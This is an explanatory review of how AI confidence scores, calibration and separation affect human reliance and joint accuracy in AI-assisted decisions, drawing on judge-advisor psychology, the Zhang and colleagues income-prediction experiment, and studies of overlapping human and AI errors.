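# Numeric confidence scores and their effect on reliance in AI-assisted decisions

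## What a confidence score is and how its effect is measured

A confidence score is a number that an AI system attaches to an answer to express how likely that answer is to be correct. A program that reads chest X-rays might output "pneumonia, 87%", and a lender's model might predict with 62% confidence that an applicant will repay a loan. The physician or loan officer looks at the same case, sees the AI's answer and score, and then accepts or overrules the answer. Researchers call this AI-assisted decision-making, and they run experiments to learn whether people who see the score decide differently, and better, than people who see only the answer.

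A confidence score gives information about an individual case that an AI's overall accuracy does not. A loan officer who knows that a model is right 80% of the time can expect one mistake in five but cannot tell which applicants it will misjudge. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore treat confidence as an estimate for a single task, separate from accuracy. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derive the ideal strategy, which is to follow the AI when its chance of being right, given the score, is higher than your own, and otherwise to keep your own answer. If the scores are trustworthy, an officer who judges 70% of applications correctly should follow the AI when its score is 90% and keep their own answer when it is 55%.

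A confidence score can matter even to someone who accepts the AI's answer. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a couple planning an outdoor wedding. If the forecast is "no rain" with 70% confidence, they may well move the wedding indoors because of the 30% chance of rain.

### Where the number comes from

Many of the experiments use classifiers, programs that sort each case into one of a fixed set of categories. A neural-network classifier computes a raw number for each category. The softmax formula raises *e* to the power of each raw number and divides each result by their total, so that the percentages add up to 100%. Raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The program gives the category with the highest percentage as its answer, and that percentage is the confidence score. In a yes-or-no task the score cannot fall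 below 50%, because the program would then have chosen the other answer.

Large language models produce free text one fragment at a time and have no such list of categories. Developers can derive a confidence score from the probabilities the model assigned to the fragments of its answer, or from how often the answer recurs when they ask the same question many times. They can also ask the model to write a percentage after its answer. That percentage is generated text like the rest of the reply, and it need not equal any probability the model computed.

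Some experiments simulate the AI instead of using a working model, including 7 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Writing the answers and scores in advance lets researchers decide exactly how trustworthy the scores will be.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every confidence level, so that a share *p* of all answers with score *p* is correct. An AI is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy and underconfident when it is lower.

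A single case cannot show whether a score is calibrated. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that an answer given at 0.7 turns out either right or wrong, and so misses by 0.3 or by 0.7 whatever happens. The match appears only over a group, as when seven of ten answers at 0.7 are right. Analysts therefore sort answers into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers there. The expected calibration error condenses these comparisons into one number:

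$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *M* is the number of bins, and |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*. For each bin, acc is the share of correct answers and conf is the average score. The formula weights the absolute difference between acc and conf in each bin by the bin's size.

Suppose an AI gives twenty answers, ten at 90% confidence and ten at 60%. Seven of the first ten are right, and six of the second ten. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 for the first ten and zero for the second ten. Each group holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

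Some experiments use a coarser test and compare only the averages. Li and colleagues, for instance, define an AI as overconfident when its average score exceeds its overall accuracy. This test can miss miscalibration. If eight of the ten answers at 60% had been right, underconfidence in that bin would have cancelled overconfidence in the other. The AI's average score and accuracy would both have been 75%, but its expected calibration error would have been 0.20.

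The softmax formula does not guarantee calibration. Guo and colleagues traced the overconfidence of the networks of their day partly to training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still improve its objective by raising the scores. They also described a simple correction, temperature scaling, which divides all the raw numbers by one constant before the softmax step. With a constant of 2, the 67% in the earlier example becomes 51%, and the answer stays the same. Developers choose the constant by checking the scores against examples kept out of training.

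### Separation

A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which answers to doubt. If an AI attaches 75% to every answer and is right 75% of the time, its expected calibration error is zero, but the score doesn't help a person tell right answers from wrong ones. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a classifier that ignores its input, gives every case the same probabilities and still has zero calibration error. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that such a constant forecast can even get a lower error than honest, informative predictions.

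The constant AI lacks separation, the degree to which scores distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, whatever their average level. Psychologists call this property metacognitive sensitivity, and forecasters call it discrimination or resolution. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant AI has an AUC of 0.5, the value for uninformative scores, and the maximum is 1.

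Confidence scores can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a hypothetical respondent who gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. If this respondent is right three times in four, the expected calibration error is about 0.25. Someone who knew the pattern could catch every mistake, but someone who took the 99% at face value would accept them all.

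Calibration is also easier to fix than separation. In the twenty-answer example, a developer could reduce the calibration error to zero by relabelling every 90% as 70%. The AUC would stay at about 0.55 because relabelling doesn't change the order of the answers. Li and Steyvers note that improving separation typically requires changing the model or its training.

Separation can let a person who follows the ideal rule do better than either the person or the AI alone. If a person is right on 70% of cases and an AI is right on 75%, and the AI scores every case at 75%, the person does best by always following it and is right 75% of the time. If the AI instead accurately scores half the cases at 95% and the other half at 55%, its overall accuracy is still 75%, but a person who follows it on the first half and answers the second half alone will be right on 82.5%. This assumes that the person is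 still right on 70% of the second half. If the person is right on only 55% of those cases, as the AI is, the gain disappears.

### The human-first procedure

Most experiments follow a design that psychologists first used to study how people take advice from one another. The participant answers a case alone, sees the AI's answer and its confidence score, and then keeps or changes the first answer. Some experiments also give outcome feedback, telling participants the correct answer after each case. The usual template is an income-prediction experiment in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020).

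To isolate the effect of the score, researchers randomly assign participants to see the AI's answer either with the score or without it. A difference in final decisions between the two groups is then due to the score. Comparing participants' answers before and after they see the AI's advice measures the effect of having the advice at all.

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used this answer-first procedure, in which participants answer before seeing the AI's advice. Four studies, including some of those 20, showed the advice straight away. That is closer to how many people encounter AI at work, but it leaves no record of what the person would have answered alone. Participants who answer first may defend their answer harder, or think harder about the case, than a busy professional who sees the AI's advice first.

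### Measures of reliance and accuracy

Reliance means acting on the AI's advice. An invented set of 100 yes-or-no cases shows how researchers measure it. The AI is right on 75 of them, and the person's first answer is right on 65. Both are right on 50 cases and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the remaining 40, with the AI right on 25 and the person right on 15. After seeing the AI's advice, the person switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 25 disagreements where the AI is right, and in 5 of the 15 where it is wrong.

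| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's, out of all cases | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| Switch rate | Disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer | 20 of 40 = 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | Correct switches, out of cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 15 of 25 = 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | Own answers correctly kept, out of cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 10 of 15 = 67% |
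| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Correct final answers, out of all disagreements | 25 of 40 = 62.5% |
| Joint accuracy | Correct final answers, out of all cases | 75 of 100 = 75% |

The agreement rate overstates the AI's influence, since in 60 of the 80 matching cases the person had already given the same answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider the switch rate the stricter measure. The switch rate leaves out whether switching was a good idea, which the concept of appropriate reliance covers. Appropriate reliance usually means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, although *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) says the literature does not define the term well.

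Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced the two relative rates in the table to make the idea measurable. Earlier studies had often counted how frequently people ended up with the AI's answer when it was correct. In the invented example that figure is 65 out of 75, or 87%, but in 50 of those 65 cases the person was right from the start. The two relative rates exclude such cases and measure the two kinds of mistake separately. A person who switches too readily has a low relative self-reliance, and one who sticks with wrong answers has a low relative AI reliance. Many papers call these failures over-reliance and under-reliance.

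Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either is alone. The invented person falls short of this, since advice raised their accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the AI alone would also have scored 75%. Someone who always sided with whichever was right when the two disagreed would have reached 90%. Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance requires people to perform better with the AI's advice than either they or the AI would alone.

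A confidence score can change reliance without changing accuracy. Suppose that adding a score leads the same person to make 18 correct switches and 8 wrong ones. The switch rate rises from 50% to 65%, but joint accuracy stays at 75%. If correct switches had instead risen to 20 while wrong ones stayed at 5, the switch rate would have risen only to 62.5%, but joint accuracy would have reached 80%, higher than the AI's accuracy alone. An experiment that reports only the switch rate cannot distinguish these two outcomes.

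When people estimate a quantity instead of making a choice, researchers often measure reliance with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a fraction of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first estimates 40, is advised 60 and settles on 55 has given the advice a weight of 0.75.

### Why reported trust is a weaker measure

Many studies also measure how much participants say they trust the AI, usually on a rating scale. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option, and another who generally trusts the adviser but rejects a particular recommendation. A single rating at the end of a session covers all the cases together, so researchers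 cannot tell from it whether the participant trusted the AI on the right ones. A participant may rate an AI highly just because it kept agreeing with them.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. Nizri and colleagues collected both ratings and actions because they suspected that people find it hard to rate their trust precisely, and that their choices would indicate it more accurately. Questions are still better for measuring beliefs that choices do not reveal, such as whether a participant has noticed that the AI's scores are too high.

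## How people weigh confident and hesitant human advisors

Psychologists studied how people respond to a human advisor's confidence long before computer scientists began showing users an AI's confidence score, and most AI experiments borrow the psychologists' design. The older studies suggest that people tend to believe a confident advisor until they learn that the confidence is unwarranted, and that they often don't learn this. People may respond to a confident AI in a similar way.

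### The judge-advisor experiment

In a judge-advisor experiment, one participant, the judge, makes a decision after receiving an opinion from another person, the advisor. Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced the design in 1995. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, used a simple version with 30 students. Each student first estimated the years of 15 historical events. The student then saw each question again, with their own first estimate and another student's, which a computer drew at random from 50 collected earlier, and gave a final estimate. Students earned a small bonus each time their final estimate was closer than average. Nobody saw the correct answers.

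Yaniv computed the weight of advice for each answer as

$$w = \frac{|f - i|}{|a - i|}$$

Here *i* is the initial estimate, *a* the advice and *f* the final estimate. One of Yaniv's sample questions is when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student first answers 1905, sees the advice 1830 and settles on 1885. The student has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.27.

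That was also the average weight in the experiment, and 28 of the 30 students gave the advice less than half the weight on average. This caution makes estimates less accurate. The canal opened in 1869, so the student who settles on 1885 is off by 16 years, while one who went halfway would have been off by less than two. Averaging helps here because the two guesses err in opposite directions, as independent guesses often do. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and found that people usually move about one third of the way toward the advice. They found weaker evidence of this discounting when people choose between options, as they more often do with AI advice, than when they estimate a quantity.

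Yaniv's explanation is that judges know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. When the advisor states a confidence level, the judge still doesn't know those reasons but learns how strong the advisor thinks they are.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Early experiments let advisors' confidence arise naturally. Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) did this and found that confident advisors were more persuasive. In a later experiment, the same researchers compared five possible predictors of whether a judge would match the advisor's answer: the judge's trust, the advisor's confidence, the advisor's accuracy, whether the judge and advisor already knew each other, and whether the judge could set the advisor's pay. Trust and confidence were both associated with matching, but only confidence predicted it in a regression on all five.

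The judges in the 2001 experiments may have been sensible to trust confident advisors. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that the more confident advisors in those experiments also tended to be more accurate. The advisors earned money when the judge got the answer right, and both the advisors and the judges knew this. To test whether people follow confidence for its own sake, researchers have to vary confidence while holding accuracy fixed.

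In the three experiments in Paul Price and Eric Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), college students read two fictional financial advisors' estimates of the chance that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme percentages for the same stocks. According to Wake Forest University's announcement of the results, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), there were 24 stocks and both advisors called the same number correctly. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident advisor.

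The students also thought the overconfident advisor knew more, and in the third experiment they believed that advisor had made more correct calls. Price and Stone gave the name "confidence heuristic" to this tendency to assume that a more confident advisor is more knowledgeable and more often right.

Not everyone treats confidence as a sign of expertise, and people who do so don't do it in every situation. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively rate moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, unless other cues suggest that the outcome is close to certain. Advisors who make several predictions can also look more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more across predictions. Someone who is 90% sure of one stock and 55% sure of another seems to know which is easier to predict. If that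 impression is right, the advisor's confidence helps the judge tell likely successes from likely failures, which is more useful than high average confidence. Kämmer and colleagues add that people do not seem to dislike advisors merely for expressing uncertainty.

### When a confident advisor is wrong

Price and Stone's students did not see the advisor they preferred fail dramatically. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie, 2007) reports two experiments on courtroom testimony that address such a failure. According to a summary in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, participants at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants believed the unconfident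 witness more. The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it made the confident witness's certainty a less useful guide to whether their other statements were true.

In 2008 MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two more experiments in which participants chose between opposing witnesses. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained which witness seemed credible. The researchers proposed that people presume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they have evidence of how well a particular person's confidence matches their accuracy. They use "good calibration" to mean being confident when right and unconfident when wrong, which is closer to separation than to calibration in the strict sense.

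An error should reduce trust in a confident person more than in a hesitant one. Suppose a witness claims to be 95% sure, and a juror thinks there is an 80% chance that the witness is well calibrated and a 20% chance that the witness always claims 95% but is right only 60% of the time. The juror should then expect the witness's next claim to be right with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 88%. If that claim proves false, the juror should consider that a calibrated witness makes such an error 5% of the time and an overclaiming one 40% of the time. The juror began by thinking a calibrated witness four times as likely, so the error is now twice as likely to have come from an overclaiming one. The chance that the witness overclaims rises from 20% to 67%, and the expected accuracy of the next claim made at 95% falls to about 72%. One error should not reduce the juror's trust in a witness who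 says "60%" and is right 60% of the time, because the juror already expected some errors.

On these numbers, the confident witness is still a little more believable than the hesitant one (72% against 60%). Participants in the accident experiment reversed their ranking in favor of the hesitant witness. That can be rational if they suspect that people who overclaim are also less accurate than people who admit doubt, but they could equally be penalizing the confident witness for misleading them.

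Keeping track of an advisor's calibration, or how well their confidence matches their accuracy, takes effort. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited poorly calibrated informants. Five- and six-year-olds used confidence and accuracy but ignored calibration, and adults doing a second task at the same time also had trouble using it.

### Whether people find out

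The witness experiments showed participants the evidence of error. Sah and colleagues asked what happens when that evidence is missing or costs something. Their participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by assigning probabilities to fourteen ten-pound intervals. An advisor who had supposedly seen a full-body picture then named one interval and gave a percentage for their confidence in it, and participants could revise their guesses. The researchers invented the advisors, so they could pair high confidence (95% on average) or low confidence (30%) with advice that was either right or wrong on all five photographs.

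In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the five photographs. On a five-point scale of credibility, advisors who were right scored 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if hesitant. Advisors who were wrong scored 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if hesitant, so confidence made inaccurate advisors less credible. Over the five photographs, participants gave the advice of accurate advisors a weight of 0.85 and that of inaccurate advisors 0.50, and the advisor's confidence made no significant difference to these weights.

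The second study, with 377 participants, varied the feedback. One group learned for free how far off the advisor had been, one group learned nothing, and one could buy the information for a lottery ticket per photograph. The average weights on advice were these:

| Feedback on the advisor | Confident advisor | Hesitant advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
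| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Without feedback, people relied heavily on the confident advisor whether or not the advisor was accurate, giving the advice a weight of 0.77 for accurate advisors and 0.79 for inaccurate ones. These weights are far above Yaniv's 0.27, presumably because participants believed the advisor had seen a better photograph.

In the group that could pay for feedback, participants bought it about 22% of the time. Only 35% of those with a confident advisor paid at least once, against 53% of those with a hesitant one, so high confidence discouraged people from buying the feedback that would have exposed unwarranted confidence. Participants who never bought feedback gave confident advisors a weight of 0.83 and hesitant ones 0.42, while those who did buy it treated the two alike. However, participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers may simply have been more careful.

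The study's advisors were unrealistically easy to judge because each was always right or always wrong. It is probably much harder to notice that an advisor who claims 90% confidence is right only 75% of the time.

### Pairs who share their confidence

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) had two people work as equals, rather than one advising the other. Both saw the same two brief displays, and each privately decided which one contained a patch of slightly higher contrast. When they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. When partners were similarly good at the task, the pair did better than its better member did alone, even if nobody told them which answers were right, as long as they could talk. When one partner was much weaker, the pair did worse than the stronger partner would have done alone.

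The researchers explained both results with one model. Each person perceives the difference between the displays with some random noise, and a person's sensitivity *s* is higher the less noise there is. What partners communicate is confidence, meaning how large the difference looked compared with their own usual noise. The pair adds up the two confidences, counting evidence for the first display as positive and for the second as negative, and goes with the sign of the total. The pair's sensitivity is then

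$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Two equally sensitive partners together reach 1.41 times the sensitivity of either alone. If each would judge a display correctly 84% of the time, the pair judges it correctly 92% of the time. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker partner's sensitivity is more than about 41% (√2 − 1) of the stronger's. If the weaker partner is only a quarter as sensitive, and so would judge the same display correctly 60% of the time, the pair is right 81% of the time, compared with 84% for the stronger partner alone.

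The loss occurs because the partners add their confidences as if they were equally informative. When both feel equally sure, the weaker observer's judgment is weaker evidence. The best rule multiplies each person's confidence by that person's sensitivity before adding, which would bring the unequal pair to 85%, just above the stronger partner alone. But the partners would need to know how good each of them is, and they can't learn that from confidence alone.

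### What to expect of a machine advisor

If people treat a confidence score as they treat an advisor's confidence, they are likely to follow an AI more when its score is high, whether or not the score is warranted. Learning whether the AI's answers were right should weaken this effect, but people may check high-scoring answers least. A wrong answer at 95% should reduce trust in the AI more than a wrong answer at 60%. An AI that is much less accurate than a capable user could make that user's decisions worse by attaching high scores to its answers.

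A score also differs from a person's manner in ways that could change these results. Two colleagues who are both "fairly sure" may mean different things, while a score has a fixed scale on which anyone can compare 71% with 64%. Its precision may also impress people. Kämmer and colleagues cite evidence that precise advice, such as giving a river's length as 366 km instead of 400 km, makes an advisor seem more expert. A human advisor may exaggerate to win a client, whereas a classifier can be overconfident because of its training, and its developer can correct the scale afterwards.

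An AI also answers many more questions than a witness does, which gives users more chances to learn how accurate its scores are. They may still learn slowly. An AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 75% of the time makes about two or three errors in ten such answers, but a perfectly calibrated AI would also make two or more errors in about a quarter of sets of ten.

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, tested how people use advice from a machine whose ability could differ from their own. Their 135 participants each sorted 192 blurred images into 16 categories, first alone and then with advice from one of three classifiers, whose accuracy was well below, near or above that of humans. Some participants saw only the classifier's top answer. Others saw its confidence in each category as a shade of green, darker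 for higher confidence. All participants got outcome feedback.

With the weakest classifier, showing confidence raised participants' odds of switching their answer by 56% and lowered their odds of a correct final decision by 23%. With the strongest, it lowered the odds of switching by 30% and raised the odds of a correct decision by 14%. The weakest classifier's result resembles that of the unequal pairs, though participants were still more accurate on average with its advice than alone. Its confidence was also the worst calibrated of the three, so the experiment does not show whether low accuracy or misleading confidence made correct decisions less likely.

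## Income prediction, where trust followed the score and accuracy did not

In Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' image experiment, the AI whose scores did harm was both inaccurate and badly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues tested a more favourable case, an AI that had trustworthy scores and was only modestly more accurate than the people it advised. Participants sensibly followed the AI more when its score was high, but their final decisions were no more accurate than those of participants who saw no scores.

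### Guessing incomes from census profiles

Seventy-two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, guessed whether people in the 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes. One described a 50-year-old married white man with ten years of education who worked 40 hours a week in a private-sector managerial job. Next to each attribute, workers saw how many in ten people with that attribute earned more than $50,000, which was five for this man's occupation and two for his education. Workers earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

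Participants practised on 20 profiles, and the researchers then told them how accurate they and the AI had been on the last ten. In the 40 cases that followed, each participant first answered alone, then received the information about the AI that their condition allowed, and chose between their own answer and the AI's. If the two answers matched, the software recorded that answer as final. After every case, participants learned whether they and the AI had been right.

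The researchers varied three things, which made eight conditions of nine people each. Half the participants saw the AI's confidence score. Half saw the AI's answer, while the others had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without knowing its answer. Half worked with an AI that used all eight attributes, and the others with one that lacked marital status, the most informative attribute. The researchers told this last group that they knew something the AI did not.

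Participants saw each score written as a frequency, with the AI "correct N times out of 10" on people similar to the one being judged. Zhang and colleagues checked that the scores matched the AI's accuracy. But they rounded N to a whole number, so a score of 96% became "10 times out of 10", which sounds certain.

Each participant saw 40 cases, eight from each ten-point band of confidence scores between 50% and 100%. Because this sampling included many doubtful cases, the AI was right on only 75% of them, compared with 84% of ordinary census cases. It also gave the score a better chance of being useful, since a warning might matter in doubtful cases.

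### More switching above 80%

Participants who saw no score adopted the AI's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the score adopted it much more often when the score was above 80%. Between 50% and 80% the two groups differed little, though below 60% those who saw the score seemed to trust the AI slightly less.

Zhang and colleagues tested this pattern with an analysis of variance. Its F statistic compares the differences between conditions with the variation expected from noise, so a value near 1 is little evidence of an effect. Participants switched more often overall when they saw the score (F(1,64) = 4.64, *p* = .035). There was much stronger evidence that the effect of showing the score depended on its level (F(4,256) = 15.8, *p* < .001). Participants were therefore responding to the number shown for each case, not just trusting the AI more because it displayed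 numbers.

Each condition had only nine people, but the main comparison is between the 36 participants who saw scores and the 36 who did not, and each participant contributed cases from all five bands. Scores also increased switching in the conditions closest to ordinary use, where people saw the full AI's answer. There, the nine participants with scores switched more than the nine without (*p* = .011), while nine others, who saw explanations instead of scores, did not.

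The small number of participants in each condition weakens Zhang and colleagues' null results more than their positive ones. They report that the score had the same effect whether or not participants saw the AI's answer, and that knowing about marital status made no difference to trust, but with so few people, only large differences would have been detectable. Each participant's switch rate was also imprecise. A participant who disagreed with the AI on a quarter of the cases in a confidence band would have had only two chances to switch there.

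### No gain in accuracy

On their own, participants were right on 65% of cases, and the AI was right on 75%. Zhang and colleagues expected the score to improve final decisions by helping people know when to defer to the AI and when to trust themselves. But joint accuracy did not differ significantly between participants who saw the score and those who did not. The human-AI pairs also did no better than the AI alone on cases where its score was low, where the researchers had most expected human judgment to help.

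The experiment rules out a large improvement in accuracy but could have missed a gain of two or three percentage points. The accuracy of a person with a 75% chance of being right on each of 40 cases will vary by about seven points through luck alone. Comparing 36 such people with 36 others gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 4.5 points and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Differences in skill between participants reduce these chances further.

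### How disagreements limit accuracy

In a task with two possible answers, the score can matter only when the person and the AI disagree, provided that people keep an answer the AI shares. Zhang and colleagues' software guaranteed this whenever participants saw the AI's answer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, write joint accuracy as

$$\text{joint accuracy} = P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{disagree}) \times q$$

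Here *q* is the chance that the final decision is correct when the person and the AI disagree. Because there are only two possible answers, either the person or the AI must be right in each disagreement.

An invented set of 100 cases has the same accuracies as the experiment, 75% for the AI and 65% for the person:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 55 | 10 |
| **Person wrong** | 20 | 15 |

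The person and the AI disagree on 30 cases, and the AI is right on 20 of them. Always following the AI gives 75 correct answers, never following it gives 65, and tossing a coin at each disagreement gives 70 on average. Choosing correctly at every disagreement would give only 85, because both are wrong on the other 15 cases.

A score can raise accuracy here in two ways. It can make people follow the AI more often, which helps even if they do so indiscriminately, because the AI is right in two out of three disagreements. This can raise their accuracy to 75% at most. To go higher, they must take the right side in more than two thirds of the disagreements, so the score has to help them tell the 20 cases in which only the AI is right from the 10 in which only they are. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) also distinguish how much people rely on an AI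 from how well they do so, and warn that two interventions can look equally effective when one has only led people to override the AI less.

The highest accuracy a person can reach by choosing between their own answer and the AI's depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose the person is right on 65 of 100 cases and the AI on 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 9 cases, and choosing the right answer whenever they disagreed would give about 91 correct. If the person also missed all 25 cases that the AI got wrong, the ceiling would fall to 75, the same as the AI alone. How much a confidence score could help therefore can't be worked out from the two accuracies alone.

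### Hard cases for both

Zhang and colleagues explain their result by the fact that people also had difficulty with the profiles on which the AI had low confidence. People were less accurate than the AI in every band of scores, though by a smaller margin in the low ones. Extra trust at high scores changed few answers because people and the AI rarely disagreed there. At low scores, people could go back to their own judgment, but it was no better than the AI's.

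Suppose the AI gives 50 of the invented cases a confidence score of 88% and is right on 44 of them, and gives the other 50 a score of 62% and is right on 31. The scores are then perfectly calibrated. The table shows two ways the person's answers could fall. In one, the person and the AI find the same cases hard. In the other, the person is most accurate on the cases where the AI is weak.

| | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the person right | Neither right |
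|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same cases hard:** high score | 35 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| **Same cases hard:** low score | 20 | 11 | 7 | 12 |
| **Different cases hard:** high score | 30 | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| **Different cases hard:** low score | 25 | 6 | 9 | 10 |

Suppose a person follows the AI on every high score and answers the low-scoring cases alone. If the same cases are hard for both, this person gets 44 + 27 = 71 right, fewer than the 75 from always following the AI. If different cases are hard for each, the same strategy gets 44 + 34 = 78 right. The AI's answers, its scores, and the overall accuracy of the person and the AI working alone are the same in both situations.

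The AI was more accurate than Zhang and colleagues' participants in every confidence band, so with only the score to go on, they would have done best to follow the AI every time. Trusting it less when its score was below 60% could not be expected to improve their answers, even though it looked like good judgment.

The remaining possible gain comes from following the AI more on high-scoring cases, and judging by the invented numbers, it was probably small. If the same cases are hard for both the person and the AI, they disagree on 12 of the 50 high-scoring cases. Suppose the score raises the rate at which people follow the AI in those disagreements from 40% to 70%. They then make 2.7 more correct switches and 0.9 more wrong ones, which adds 1.8 points to joint accuracy. A gain that small would be undetectable with 72 people, even though the shift in trust would be easy to see in the switch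 rate.

The overlap between people's mistakes and the AI's came partly from the study's design. The numbers beside each attribute came from the same census data that trained the AI, so participants worked with a simpler version of what it had learned. The version of the AI without marital status was meant to give people an advantage, but it was right on 83% of ordinary cases, against 84% for the full AI, so the missing attribute left little for them to correct. Zhang and colleagues proposed the overlap as an explanation after seeing the results and did not vary it in the experiment. They suggest testing the idea on tasks where people and the AI make different mistakes.

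### How much errors overlap elsewhere

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) counted disagreements directly and also found that cases the AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people. They reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and rearrest prediction. For each disagreement, they looked at how a second person who had not seen the AI's answer judged the same case. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% when it was wrong.

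Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared groups of three human raters with Anthropic's model Sonnet on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The raters' majority view was right on 62.5% of the questions and the model on 65.3%. Their errors had a correlation of 0.41, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. The correlation for the invented set of 100 cases is about 0.30. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports positively correlated errors between people and language models in forecasting too. In that study, changing the models' instructions to make them err differently turned the correlation negative in only one of twelve combinations.

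Still, overlap rarely removes all room for improvement, and it did not in an experiment similar to the income one. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) reports a study that used the same census task with five attributes and an AI that was right on 70% of the cases. The 59 participants without any AI were right on 72.1% of the cases overall, and on 80% of the cases that the AI got right. The table shows how the cases divided, as estimated from these figures, beside the other studies and the invented example. All numbers in the table are percentages of cases.

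| | Both right | Only the AI right | Only people right | Neither right | AI alone | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 55 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 75 | 85 |
| *Who Should I Trust* | 56 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 70 | 86 |
| Shi and colleagues | 50 | 16 | 13 | 22 | 65 | 78 |
| Berger and colleagues | 56 | 21 | 13 | 10 | 77 | 90 |

The ceiling is 13 to 16 points above the AI's accuracy in all three studies. In *Who Should I Trust*, though, another 59 participants who saw the AI's answers with well-calibrated scores were right 72.0% of the time, no better than people working alone. They agreed with the AI more often than people working alone did, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

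By the table's estimate, these participants took the right side in about 53% of disagreements. In a separate test with 30 people, the researchers took the cases that only one party got right and applied a fixed rule, choosing the AI when its score was above 70% and the person otherwise. The rule picked the right party 66.7% of the time. At that rate, joint accuracy would have been about 76%. The comparison is rough because it combines two groups of participants, but it suggests that the scores contained useful information that people did not use.

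Berger and colleagues find a similar shortfall on average, in data where some of the AIs showed scores and others did not. People followed correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time, and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Given the shares in the table, they ended up right in about 52% of disagreements, compared with 62% if they had always followed the AI.

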